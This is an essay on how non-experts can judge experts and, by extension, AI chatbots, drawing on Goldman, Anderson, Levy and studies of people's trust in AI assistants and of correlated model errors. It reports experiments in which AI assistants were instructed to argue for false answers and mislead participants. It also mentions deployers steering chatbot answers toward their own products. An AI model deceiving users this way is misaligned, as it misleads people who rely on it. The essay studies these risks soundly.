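Someone with a little knowledge of an isolated field faces a danger that a complete novice may escape. She has to choose her advisers by her own judgment, and if that judgment is bad, she will tend to choose people who share her mistakes. Their agreement then makes her more confident. Nguyen calls this a *runaway echo chamber*. In one of his examples, a man who admires pick-up artists takes them as his moral guides. They encourage him to lie and manipulate, and approval from people like them makes him worse. Nguyen stresses that this can happen to someone who is neither lazy nor closed-minded. She may honestly seek out other opinions and still go wrong, because she uses the same faulty judgment to decide which ones are worth having.

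A simple calculation, which is not Nguyen's, shows when this happens. Suppose a beginner answers yes-or-no questions in some field and is right with probability p. She judges advisers by how often they agree with her. An adviser who is right with probability q, and whose mistakes are independent of hers, agrees with her when both are right or both are wrong, so

P(agreement) = p·q + (1 − p)·(1 − q)

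When q rises, the probability that an adviser agrees with her changes by 2p − 1 times the increase. Better advisers therefore agree with her more often if p is above one half and less often if it is below.

| How often the beginner is right | Agreement with an adviser who is right 90% of the time | Agreement with an adviser who is right 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 46% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
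| 40% | 42% | 54% |

A beginner who is right half the time can't tell which adviser is better by seeing which one agrees with her. Socrates puts everyone who is not a doctor in roughly this position. A beginner who is right 40% of the time will prefer the bad adviser, and if she adopts his opinions, she will be right only 30% of the time. Someone who is right on just 10% of questions will then agree with her on 66% of them and with the good adviser on only 34%.

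The calculation omits the reasons a good adviser can give along with her verdicts, which sometimes change people's minds. But the beginner also has to weigh those reasons with her own judgment. Her decline would stop if she got a result that she could recognise as a failure whatever she believed. An axe-thrower finds out that her teachers are bad when she misses the target, but the man with the pick-up artists may never find out, because he counts what they teach him as success.

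Nguyen treats medicine as a field where outsiders can test at least some claims, which is more plausible for some treatments than for others. If a doctor sets a broken leg badly, the patient will probably limp, and she can notice that without having studied medicine. But a daily tonic to prevent illness is a credence good, meaning that she can't tell how well it works even after taking it. Socrates' argument is therefore much stronger for the tonic than for the leg.

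### What the sceptic still has to explain

People choose competent doctors more often than they would by chance. Someone who asked a random passer-by to set a broken leg would seldom get a doctor, whereas most people who look for a doctor find one. This would be very strange if novices could not judge competence at all. But it doesn't show that they can tell an excellent doctor from a mediocre one, and a sceptic might fall back on the narrower claim that they can't.

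He might also say that patients don't judge doctors. Doctors examine and license other doctors, and patients go to somebody with a licence. This fits the *Charmides* well, because only doctors have judged doctors, but it would not explain how Athenians chose, since they had no medical licences. The patient also still has to judge which licences are worth anything, because a quack can found an institute and print certificates. If she usually gets that right, she does so without knowing any medicine.

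## The view that users can judge by results

People who know no medicine may still find good doctors by seeing how the doctors' patients fare. Those who hold this view can accept that a novice cannot assess an answer when she gets it. They think she can often assess it later, after acting on it, and should trust a source more if its earlier answers turned out well.

### Aristotle's householder

In *Politics*, Aristotle discusses whether ordinary citizens should help choose officials and judge their conduct. He considers the objection, much like Socrates' argument about doctors, that a doctor is the best person to choose a doctor and that the same should hold for every other art, including government.

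Aristotle gives two replies in *A Treatise on Government*, translated by William Ellis. The first is that people who each know less than a specialist may together judge as well as he does or better. The second is that in some arts the maker is neither the only judge of his work nor the best. The head of a household judges a house better than its builder, a steersman judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and a guest judges a feast better than the cook.

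Aristotle's claim covers more people than Plato's, since learning the flute takes years but a guest needs no training to enjoy a dinner. But Aristotle limits it to "some particular arts", whose products people outside the trade can understand. Even in these arts, users judge some qualities better than others. Someone who lives in a house will soon learn that the kitchen is dark and the roof leaks, but a beam that will rot in twenty years looks sound to her, though a builder might have warned her about it.

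Medicine is a harder case than housing. The Greek physician Galen evidently thought doctors could be tested, since he wrote a treatise called *On examinations by which the best physicians are recognized*, which Albert Iskandar translated from an Arabic version in 1988. But a patient who wants to judge her doctor by results needs more than one. A guest can judge a dinner by eating it, but she has to come back to judge the cook, because one good meal could be luck.

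### Waiting for the eclipse

A source's *track record* is how often it has been right in the past. To mark a source's old answers, a novice has to know the correct ones. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, points out that she can sometimes find these out without expertise, because what she can check depends on when and where she is. He calls a statement *esoteric* for people who need expertise to find out whether it is true, and *exoteric* for people who don't. The same statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another.

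His example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. In 2000, people without astronomical training could only guess whether this was true. On that day, anyone in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see. If someone keeps making claims like this before others can check them, and the claims keep turning out to be true, a novice can infer, without learning any astronomy, that this person has information and methods the novice lacks.

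The view that users can judge by results is a reply to the argument in the *Charmides*, since a patient who cannot check a doctor's claim when the doctor makes it can sometimes check it within a week.

Goldman applies the same reasoning to repairs. The owner of a broken air conditioner doesn't know what would fix it, but she can watch a technician work on it and feel whether the room gets cooler. He adds that luck is an unlikely explanation for a correct answer when a question has many possible answers. A doctor has to pick one medicine out of tens of thousands, and the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the moon had to find a series of steps that worked among countless others that didn't. Success at such a task is much better evidence of expertise than a correct answer to a yes-or-no question.

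Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence for a novice of the five kinds he examines, but he admits that novices often can't get it. A juror who hears two expert witnesses contradict each other, for example, is not free to investigate how often each has been right. Goldman suggests that a few experts with proven records can partly make up for this, because the students they train and the colleagues they assess probably have similar abilities. This gives novices evidence about many more people, but the evidence is weaker, since excellent scientists can have mediocre students.

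### How long a record has to be

Suppose a source has given n answers, the user has found out that all of them were right, and the source errs at a constant rate e, with each error independent of the others. The probability of such a flawless record is (1 − e)ⁿ. If this is below 5%, the record would be very surprising for a source with that error rate, and statisticians say that it excludes the rate at 95% confidence. The highest error rate that n flawless answers leave open is therefore

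e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which for larger n is roughly 3/n.

| Answers checked, all of them right | Error rates excluded at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 4 | above 53% |
| 10 | above 26% |
| 30 | above 10% |
| 100 | above 3% |
| 300 | above 1% |

A source that is wrong one time in twenty has a 21% chance of giving 30 correct answers in a row, enough to convince most people that the source is reliable. If one of the 30 answers is wrong, the user can rule out only error rates above about 15%.

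How many correct answers a user needs to see before relying on a chatbot depends on the stakes. Thirty without an error are enough for dinner ideas, where a mistake does little harm. If an error would do a thousand times as much harm as a right answer does good, the user needs an error rate below about one in a thousand. To be confident of that, she would have to check about 3,000 answers and find no errors. Few people ask 3,000 medical questions in a lifetime, let alone find out whether each answer was right.

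The calculation also assumes that the user picked the source before seeing its record. If a thousand financial advisers each toss a coin every year for ten years to predict whether the market will rise or fall, about one of them will be right every time. An investor who finds him afterwards has learned nothing about whether he will be right next year. The source must also stay the same, which AI systems often don't. A user who has spent months learning how often a chatbot is right about her work may find that the developer has replaced the model behind it. And the record must cover questions like the one she is asking now, since success on one kind may not carry over to another.

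### What people do with a record

Even a short record is useful only if people pay attention to it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong et al., 2026) tested whether they do. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool. It falls, because the rock displaces its own weight of water while in the canoe but only its own volume once it has sunk. In a preliminary study, 19% of people got this right.

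Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The adviser built up a record over the first four conversations. A *helpful* adviser argued for the correct answer every time, a *mixed* one half the time and an *unhelpful* one never. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always argued against the participant's own answer. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback. The researchers registered their hypotheses and designs for all four experiments in advance.

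The table gives the share of participants who adopted the AI assistant's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Feedback | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

When people received feedback, they relied much more on assistants that had been right, but without feedback an assistant's record made no detectable difference. In Experiment 2, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The gap between 48% and 38% in Experiment 3 was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that people preferred the bad assistant.

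The percentages in Experiment 3 are lower because the researchers chose the last question differently. In Experiments 1 and 2 it was one the participant felt unsure about, but in Experiment 3 it was the one she had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant was always wrong. Experiment 3 is the best evidence that feedback caused the difference, because the researchers randomly assigned people to get feedback or not.

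The assistant's last answer in Experiment 3 was always false. It misled 67% of the people who had received feedback on a helpful assistant, but only 38% of those who had dealt with a helpful assistant without feedback. Feedback had taught the first group to trust a source that deserved it, which made them more likely to be misled the one time it was wrong. Users who judge by results can learn how much to rely on a source in general, but not which of its answers to reject.

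People also seemed to begin with a high level of trust and then lose it when they saw errors. In Experiment 1, when participants disagreed with the unhelpful assistant, it persuaded 56% of them in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. They still kept some trust in it. In the fifth conversation, which concerned a question they were unsure about, 61% followed it, although they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. It is hard to say whether participants learned too little from four errors, because someone who answers by tossing a coin will be wrong four times in a row one time in sixteen.

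Participants could not tell from feedback why an assistant was wrong. In Experiment 1, someone had instructed the unhelpful assistant to mislead them, but they thought it about as likely that it had made mistakes. The difference matters to anyone who relies on a source's record, because an honest but ignorant source will probably keep making errors at about the same rate, while a dishonest one can give good advice until it has a reason not to.

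### Whether true answers persuade more

If true answers were more persuasive than false ones, people could get some of the benefit of feedback without receiving any. Jones and colleagues found only a small advantage for true answers. They pooled the first conversations from all four experiments with the last ones from Experiments 1, 2 and 4, and looked at cases where the AI assistant disagreed with the participant. The assistant persuaded people 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 71% of the time when it didn't. If a source were right in half of such cases and people accepted its answers at these rates, 53% of the answers they accepted would be true.

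The advantage grew with participants' initial confidence, from about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident in their first answer to about 17 points for those who were 90% confident. So the people best able to resist false answers were already confident and right, and they needed advice least. Confidence alone was a poor guide, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. In Experiment 3, the advantage did not appear when the assistant gave a one-line hint instead of a conversation.

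People who resisted a false answer did not then distrust the assistant. In the early conversations of Experiment 3, participants without feedback accepted 81% of the true answers they had disagreed with and 48% of the false ones, but by the last conversation the two assistants were about equally persuasive. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

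### Human advisers

In Experiment 4, some participants got advice from another participant, whom the researchers had told which answer to argue for. Across all conversations, the AI system persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers did so 65% of the time. A good record helped the AI system a great deal but made little difference for human advisers. In the last conversation, participants followed 51% of human advisers with a perfect record and 45% of those with a mixed one, a difference that could be due to chance.

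Jones and colleagues suggest that human advisers undermined their good records with bad explanations. Even when arguing for a true answer, the advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI system. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Anyone who judged only by results would ignore such mistakes and trust an adviser who had been right four times out of four. But the advisers with perfect records had been right only because the researchers had assigned them the correct answers, and participants may have noticed that some advisers did not understand what they were defending.

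The human advisers were also worse at defending false answers. In the last conversation, they persuaded 65% of people when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued for a false answer, compared with 78% and 63% for the AI system. The experiment was too small to establish that arguing for the truth helps human advisers more than it helps AI systems.

### How far the experiments generalise

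The researchers told the assistants in these experiments which answer to defend and allowed them to lie, whereas most chatbot errors are unintended and may be easier or harder to spot. Experiments 1 to 3 used GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, and undergraduates at one American university. Experiment 4 used GPT-5 and adults recruited online, but everyone in it received feedback, so the finding that people learn nothing without feedback comes only from students. Participants had five short conversations and no financial reason to get the answers right. Someone who uses a chatbot every day for a year might learn more.

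Earlier research gives some reason to expect this. According to Jones and colleagues, a 2000 study by Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people could recognise good advisers without explicit feedback. The advisers estimated the years of historical events. Anyone who knows roughly when the United States was founded can tell that an adviser who dates its constitution to 1450 is a poor one. A choice between two options provides no such clue, and a fluent argument may make a bad answer seem less absurd. But real questions often allow absurd answers, so people may sometimes do better than the participants in Experiments 2 and 3.

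### Results that come late, have other causes or never come

A more serious objection is that feedback in real life is rarely as good as in Experiment 1. Jones and colleagues mention that it may arrive long after people act on financial, dietary or career advice. The outcome may also depend on many things besides the advice, as when someone applies for a job. For many historical, personal and political questions, feedback may never arrive.

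Late results are of limited use even when they are clear. A woman who asks whether to retrain as a nurse may know in ten years whether it was a good idea, but by then she will have only one result to judge by, and the system that advised her will probably no longer be available. Jones and colleagues, for example, had to switch models for Experiment 4 because OpenAI had stopped offering GPT-4.5.

A result is harder to interpret when it could have several causes. Suppose 80% of people with a certain illness recover on their own and 90% recover with the right treatment. If a patient thinks her doctor's treatment is equally likely to be right or useless, and she then recovers, she should raise the probability that it is right only from 50% to 53%. Ten recoveries from ten such illnesses would raise it to 76%. By contrast, suppose a car that won't start has a 1% chance of starting on its own by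 the next day and a 90% chance after the right repair. If it starts after the repair, the owner's confidence in the mechanic's diagnosis should rise from 50% to about 99%.

Goldman says that novices can see a treated system recover faster than untreated ones do. His repair examples are convincing, but for many illnesses novices cannot see this, because a patient doesn't know how she would have done without the treatment. She would have to do medical research, comparing many patients who had the treatment with many who didn't.

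A defender of judging by results can reply that much everyday advice is more like the car. How far this is true of AI systems varies widely from one use to another.

| Request | What the user soon finds out | What she may never find out |
|---|---|---|
| Code for a small program | Whether it runs and handles the cases she tries | Whether it fails on rare inputs or lets intruders in |
| A recipe | Whether the dish tastes good | Whether a bad result was due to the recipe or her oven |
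| Tax advice | Whether the software accepts the form | Whether she paid too much |
| A historical claim | Nothing, in most cases | Whether it is true |

Code gives the fastest feedback, and a programmer can collect 30 results in an afternoon. But these results show only that the code works in the cases she has tried. A program that stores customers' passwords without protecting them still runs normally, so she may not notice the flaw until someone steals them.

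Recipes are the kind of example Aristotle used, and a guest can still judge the taste of a dish well, but she is worse at judging whether it is safe. Bad instructions for preserving beans at home may leave dangerous bacteria alive in only a few jars, so a family can follow them for years without getting sick.

With tax advice, the feedback is biased as well as slow. The tax office may write to a user two years after bad advice made her pay too little, but she may never hear about a deduction it made her overlook. Suppose a chatbot makes ten errors in a hundred answers, and half of them are missed deductions. A user who counts the letters she gets will put its error rate at 5% at most and trust it too much.

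A false claim about history usually has no effect on the person who believes it, so someone can ask a chatbot about medieval trade every evening for years without learning from the consequences how reliable it is. She could look up some of the answers in an encyclopedia, but that would only show whether the two sources agree, and she would still have to decide how far to trust the encyclopedia.

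## The view that novices can judge the source by indirect signs

Someone who cannot check a claim about medieval trade can still find out who made it, whether other historians agree and who paid for the research. Goldman uses indirect signs like these to answer Hardwig's defence of blind trust. A layperson who lacks an expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have her own reasons to believe that the expert's are good. Goldman imagines a person with her eyes closed while somebody nearby describes the passing traffic. If she opens her eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold, she should stop believing him, even before she looks at the traffic.

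Goldman's main case is a novice who hears two supposed experts contradict each other. Besides their track records, he suggests she consider how they argue, whether other experts agree with them, what credentials they have and whether they have a stake in the answer. Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, argues that anyone with a high-school education and web access can apply signs like these. If so, a democracy can base its policies on science that most voters cannot assess. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, agrees that these are the right signs, but argues that in lasting disputes, where novices most need help, only an expert could apply them well.

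### Performance in argument

A novice listening to a debate usually can't tell whether the arguments are sound. Goldman thinks the novice may still notice that one speaker rebuts every point while the other leaves objections unanswered, and the best explanation may be that the first speaker knows more. He treats quick and smooth replies as much weaker evidence, because coaching can produce them.

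Anderson describes a debate between a man who rejects evolution and a palaeontologist. The man says that there are no fossils of transitional forms between species. The palaeontologist lists a series that runs from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, with the nostrils moving gradually to the top of the head. The man then repeats his claim. Even someone who knows nothing about whales can see that he hasn't replied. But Anderson concedes that if the man had said that two of the animals were reptiles, his answer would have had the form of a rational reply, and a novice could not have faulted him for failing to reply.

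Levy objects that an industry can pay people who always have an answer ready. He expects well-prepared debaters to outperform real experts in debate every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too. Having ready answers is therefore a sign that helps a novice spot people who cannot keep up an argument, but not choose between two fluent speakers. Most long-running public disputes have fluent speakers on both sides.

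### Agreement by other experts

Goldman's objection to the intuitive rule of siding with the larger number of experts is that some people would agree with an expert whatever he said. If a guru's followers believe everything he believes, their agreement is no further evidence that he is right, even though each follower is exactly as reliable as he is. Similarly, a rumor doesn't become more credible when another person repeats it.

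He makes the point precise with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Let H be the claim that the answer to some question is yes, and suppose that two sources, X and Y, both say yes. Then

odds of H after hearing both = odds of H before × A × B

A = P(X says yes | H) / P(X says yes | not H)

B = P(Y says yes | X says yes, and H) / P(Y says yes | X says yes, and not H)

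A is the first opinion's contribution to the odds, and B is the second's. If Y is a blind follower, both probabilities in B are 1, so B is 1 and Y's opinion doesn't change the odds. The same happens if Y repeats X's opinion only 40% of the time, whether it is true or false, because B is then 0.4/0.4, which is also 1. A second opinion raises the odds only if its holder is more likely to agree with the first source when that source is right than when it is wrong.

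Suppose a novice thinks yes and no are equally likely, and a source that is right 80% of the time says yes. The odds of yes are now four to one, a probability of 80%. The table shows what happens to these odds when a second source also says yes.

| Second source | Agrees when the first is right | Agrees when the first is wrong | Probability that yes is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first | 80% | 20% | 94% |
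| A copy of the first | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Partly dependent on the first | 90% | 60% | 86% |

Each of these second sources is right 80% of the time, so a novice who looked only at their reliability would see no difference between them. But the independent source contradicts 80% of the first source's errors, the partly dependent one 40%, and the copy none.

A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. Suppose a guru and 99 blind followers say yes, while two people who are independent of him and of each other say no, and each person is right 80% of the time. The guru's side multiplies the odds of yes by 4 and the other side divides them by 16, so there is an 80% probability that the answer is no. Goldman's own example is creationism. Even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he would not advise a novice to side with them, because he assumes that creationists depend more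 on their leaders' opinions than evolutionary scientists do.

A second expert's opinion can add evidence even if he got it from the first. He may have listened to the first expert's reasons, thought of objections the first had missed and found answers to them, so he might have noticed a mistake. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices could presume experts' opinions were independent until they had evidence against it, and so simply count the experts on each side. Goldman replied that people in the same field are often influenced by the same third person, so the presumption would often be false.

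Levy thinks novices cannot judge independence at all, because some dependence is normal in science. Members of a large research team often can't repeat each other's work, and a biologist accepts much of evolutionary theory on trust. How much dependence is healthy differs from field to field, and only an insider can know. People who deny climate change use this difficulty. They can admit that most scientists disagree with them and blame groupthink.

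Goldman can answer that a novice doesn't need to know exactly how dependent the experts are on one another. Their agreement has some weight if B is above 1, and she may have evidence that it is. Anderson recounts a dispute over a 1998 study that found a steep recent rise in Northern Hemisphere temperatures. After critics attacked the study, the US National Academy of Sciences investigated, found errors but confirmed the main result, and other scientists reached the same conclusion by different methods. Scientists who correct each other in public do not simply repeat what their colleagues say. This reply shows that the consensus has some weight, but not how much.

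### Credentials

Goldman treats a degree or a licence as a special case of agreement among experts. Established experts award it when they are satisfied that a candidate has mastered their methods and accepts what they regard as the basic facts. It is therefore only as reliable as their own knowledge. He cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals have far less expertise than their credentials suggest.

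Anderson ranks people by expertise, from laypersons, through scientists trained in other fields, to active researchers in the field and finally its leaders. A novice can recognise the leaders by their prizes and membership of bodies such as the National Academy of Sciences. Anderson shows the difference this can make with the example of a petition against the theory of global warming. By 2008 it claimed 31,072 signatures, but only 3,697 of the signers claimed degrees in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences, which a novice can count without knowing anything about the climate. When *Scientific American* sampled 30 signers who claimed doctorates in climate science, it found one active researcher.

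Levy replies that in lasting disputes both sides have people with excellent credentials. For example, Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, supported the campaign against climate science. Anderson could say that Seitz was a physicist, not a climate scientist. But climate science draws heavily on physics, as Levy points out in discussing another physicist, so a novice can't tell from a degree alone whether someone is speaking outside their field.

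People don't always give the same weight to the same credentials. Anderson describes an experiment in which Dan Kahan and colleagues showed participants photographs and strong academic credentials of supposed climate science authors. When an author called global warming a serious risk, 89% of participants with egalitarian and communitarian values agreed that he was a trustworthy expert, but only 23% of those with hierarchical and individualist values did. When the same authors called the risk low, 51% of the first group and 86% of the second considered them trustworthy experts. Many participants were evidently judging the expert by his conclusion, which they could not assess.

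### Interests and biases

If exactly one of two conflicting experts has a reason to lie, Goldman says, a novice should trust the other one more. Interests can also distort sincere opinions. An expert witness whom defence lawyers regularly hire, for example, has a reputation with them to protect. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have paid for studies of the more promising drugs, so the difference doesn't prove that they influenced the results. Either way, if 95% of company-sponsored studies avoid an unfavourable conclusion, a reader learns little about a drug from hearing that one more of them has done so.

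Levy notes that in public disputes each side accuses the other of having been bought. Climate scientists don't receive oil money, but many depend on research grants, and all care about their reputations. Their defenders often say that a scientist who overturned the consensus would become famous. Levy answers that overturning it would take years of work in many laboratories, and that social and financial pressure could prevent anyone from starting. He believes that climate scientists are less compromised than people paid by the oil industry, but that a novice who is really unsure cannot establish this.

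The objection hardly affects the case Goldman described, in which a novice has excellent evidence that one expert is biased and no evidence that the other is. Goldman admits that a bias shared by a whole field is much harder to detect. A shared bias also makes agreement among experts less valuable as evidence, because they will tend to make the same mistakes.

### Whether the signs can create trust or only extend it

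Overall, Levy concludes that indirect signs help people extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the major universities and newspapers will trust the climate scientists they endorse, while someone who trusts a broadcaster that doubts climate change will trust the experts it invites. Both look for credentials and agreement, and both distrust people with suspicious funding. The second person goes wrong because she started from unreliable sources, and she would rely on those same sources to check more credentials. Levy compares her to an expert who judges questions outside his own field, a practice philosophers call *epistemic trespassing*. If a virologist's opinion on the economic costs of a lockdown is unreliable, Levy sees no reason to expect a novice's to be better.

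Anderson gives a different explanation. She thinks Americans can judge whom to trust about the climate, but many are not disposed to do so because of misleading news reports, a lack of contact with people who disagree, and a reluctance to believe experts whose findings threaten their values. If she is right, a doubter who spent an evening looking at the evidence about the experts would usually end up trusting the right ones. If Levy is right, the doubter usually wouldn't. Anderson did such a search herself and found it easy, but she relied mostly on Wikipedia, which she trusted and a doubter may not.

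Little research addresses this directly. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, find no systematic empirical account of how novices choose experts, so they draw on the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier's review of how people assess messages in general. According to the review, people consider, among other things, whether the source has been right before, how many others agree and whether the source has an incentive to be careful. This is close to Goldman's list, and it supports Levy's claim that people already use the signs. But Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo also criticise Goldman for assuming that novices are competent and unbiased, when their failures often follow social and cultural patterns, which fits Anderson's account better.

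Goldman has a good reply to the claim that the signs cannot create trust. If a novice trusts an astronomer because an eclipse came on the day he predicted, and then trusts the people he vouches for, her trust begins with something she has seen. Levy answers that in lasting disputes the records are contested too. Climate sceptics, for example, claim that scientists have manipulated the temperature data. Levy is right about such disputes, but nobody disputes that the eclipse came. The problem with Goldman's reply is that a long chain of recommendations separates the astronomer from an expert on, say, vaccines, and every link weakens the evidence.

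Levy's argument also covers fewer cases than its conclusion suggests. He admits that the signs filter out some bad testimony, and says that where a sign is useful, people have usually applied it already. The remaining disputes are therefore those in which the signs failed, often because someone with money worked to make them fail. A patient choosing a surgeon seldom faces such a dispute. If 90% of competent surgeons and 30% of incompetent ones had a certain qualification, seeing it would triple the odds that a surgeon was competent. The qualification would lose this value if incompetent surgeons learned to obtain it as easily as competent ones.

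### Asking a second chatbot

A user who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask it again or try another company's chatbot. By Goldman's analysis, this helps only if the second answer is less likely to match the first when the first is wrong than when it is right.

Asking a model the same question again may reveal little about whether its answer is right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed tests in which graduate students put difficult multiple-choice questions to OpenAI models 50 times each. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1's most frequent answer was right 48% of the time. When it gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts, that answer was right 52% of the time, so consistency was almost no evidence of correctness. Consistency was more informative for a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, when the students told it to reason step by step. Its most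 frequent answer was right 58% of the time overall and 72% of the time when it was that consistent. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Different models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choices would have matched a third of the time. On another set of questions, most of which had ten options, the paper compared 349 models. When two of them were both wrong, their answers matched 42% of the time, compared with the 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

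These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't directly give the probabilities in Goldman's formula. To see what they could mean for a user, suppose two chatbots each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, and the second is wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong. Suppose also that when both are wrong, they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The second then agrees with 87.5% of the first one's right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, so an answer they agree on is right 92% of the time. If their errors were independent and random, it would be right 98% of the time. Agreement still raises the chance that an answer is right from 80% to 92%, but agreed answers are wrong about four times as often as the user would expect from independent sources.

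The overlap may be larger for forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If three forecasters make errors of equal size, averaging their forecasts reduces the mean squared error by only about 15% when the errors have a correlation of 0.77, but by just over half when the correlation is 0.2. But some of the correlation may be harmless, because two forecasters who both rightly give rain a 70% chance will have the same error as each other whether or not it rains.

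A user might hope to choose a second chatbot that is unlike the first. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested this approach with 38 models and ten sets of questions. They measured how similar two models' writing was by how well their texts compressed together, after adjusting for character frequency. They then measured how often the two gave the same wrong answer, on a scale from 0 (no more than expected by chance) to 1 (the maximum). The most similar pairs scored 0.167 and the least similar scored 0.086. Similarity in meaning alone made almost no difference, with scores of 0.141 and 0.139, so a tendency to express different ideas doesn't by itself make a second chatbot a better check.

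The scores may also look more reassuring than they should, because Tieman and Markou estimated chance agreement from how often the other models gave the same wrong answers. When nearly every model makes the same mistake, their method counts the agreement as chance, although these are the mistakes a user is least likely to discover by asking another model.

Levy's objection about independence is very strong here. Kim and colleagues found two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A careful user who consulted both would have thought she had a second opinion when she had little more than a copy of the first. Kim and colleagues needed thousands of questions with known answers to discover this.

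Disagreement is more useful to her, because if two chatbots give incompatible answers, at least one is wrong, however much they have in common. She can then look for a source that reached its answer in another way, such as a pharmacist. A web page may be less independent than it seems, because the chatbot may have learned its answer from that page during training.

### A chatbot's interests and credentials

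The people who build and deploy a chatbot have income and reputations to protect, even though the chatbot itself does not. A company that sells subscriptions benefits when users come back, which gives it a reason to prefer answers that please them. A shop can instruct the chatbot on its website to recommend the shop's own products. Chatbot users rarely see the instructions or ratings that shaped an answer, whereas readers of a drug study can often find the sponsor's name in the article. Users can still be more careful with questions on which the developer has something to gain, such as whether to buy a more expensive version. Asking a second chatbot is a poor check on some of these questions, because all developers benefit if people rely on chatbots more.

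Anderson's tests of honesty and responsibility are also hard to apply to chatbots. She advises novices to distrust people who repeat claims after others have refuted them. But a user who corrects a chatbot can't see whether it makes the same claim to the next person. Chatbots also produce fluent replies to almost any objection, so how well they argue is doubtful evidence of what they know.

A chatbot's closest equivalent to a credential may be its developer's reputation. Levy says that anyone can see whether ChatGPT is working, because it produces obvious nonsense or nothing when it breaks down. A company can earn a good reputation by preventing such failures. But a chatbot also seems to be working when it gives a wrong answer in clear prose, so the company's reputation is weak evidence that the chatbot's answers are correct.

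Another AI system could act as the examiner. Kim and colleagues tried this by using one model's answers as the key for marking other models. This method overstated the accuracy of less accurate models, especially those from the same company as the examiner, because it counted shared mistakes as correct. It understated the accuracy of more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever the examiner had made a mistake.

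That leaves examinations with reliable answer keys. When a person passes a medical examination, patients can reasonably assume she has skills it didn't test, such as asking about symptoms a patient forgot to mention, because people who pass have usually trained with real patients. A chatbot's pass doesn't support the same assumption. The systems that Bean and colleagues tested usually named a relevant condition but often chose the wrong course of action. A chatbot's score can serve as a credential only after someone has tested the chatbot on the kind of question users will ask, in the way they will ask it.

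## The view that others should test the system for the user

Individual users would not need to judge an AI system's answers if competent people had measured how often the system is right and published the result. Testing could work as it does for aspirin. Chemists check what the tablets contain, doctors compare patients who take them with patients who don't, and a regulator decides whether a company may sell them. Someone with a headache needs to know only how many tablets to take and when not to take any.

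Testers can run checks that individual users can't. No patient will check the roughly 3,000 answers needed to be confident that a chatbot errs less than once in a thousand, but a team of doctors could write and mark that many questions once, and millions of people could use the result. Testers can also compare groups of people. In the Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, and stopped the trial early because these people developed more cancer than the control group. A participant who fell ill could not have known whether the pills contributed, since she was already at high risk.

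### Justified without knowing why

A user who relies on other people's tests usually can't say why an answer is right. According to *process reliabilism*, a theory Goldman proposed in 1979, she may not need to, because a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain the process. Most people can't explain how their eyes work, but they are justified in believing that a bus is coming when they see one.

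Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, quote Goldman's example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes you a good cup today, you will probably get a good one tomorrow. A good cup from an unreliable machine is luck, and gives you little reason to expect another. Reliability in this sense is a long-run tendency, so a single good or bad result doesn't show whether a system is reliable.

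A well-known objection comes from the philosopher Laurence BonJour. He imagined a man who is a reliable clairvoyant but has no evidence that he or anyone else has such a power. The man comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. His belief comes from a reliable process, yet it seems irrational for him to hold it. Someone who trusts a reliable chatbot without knowing anything about its accuracy is in much the same position.

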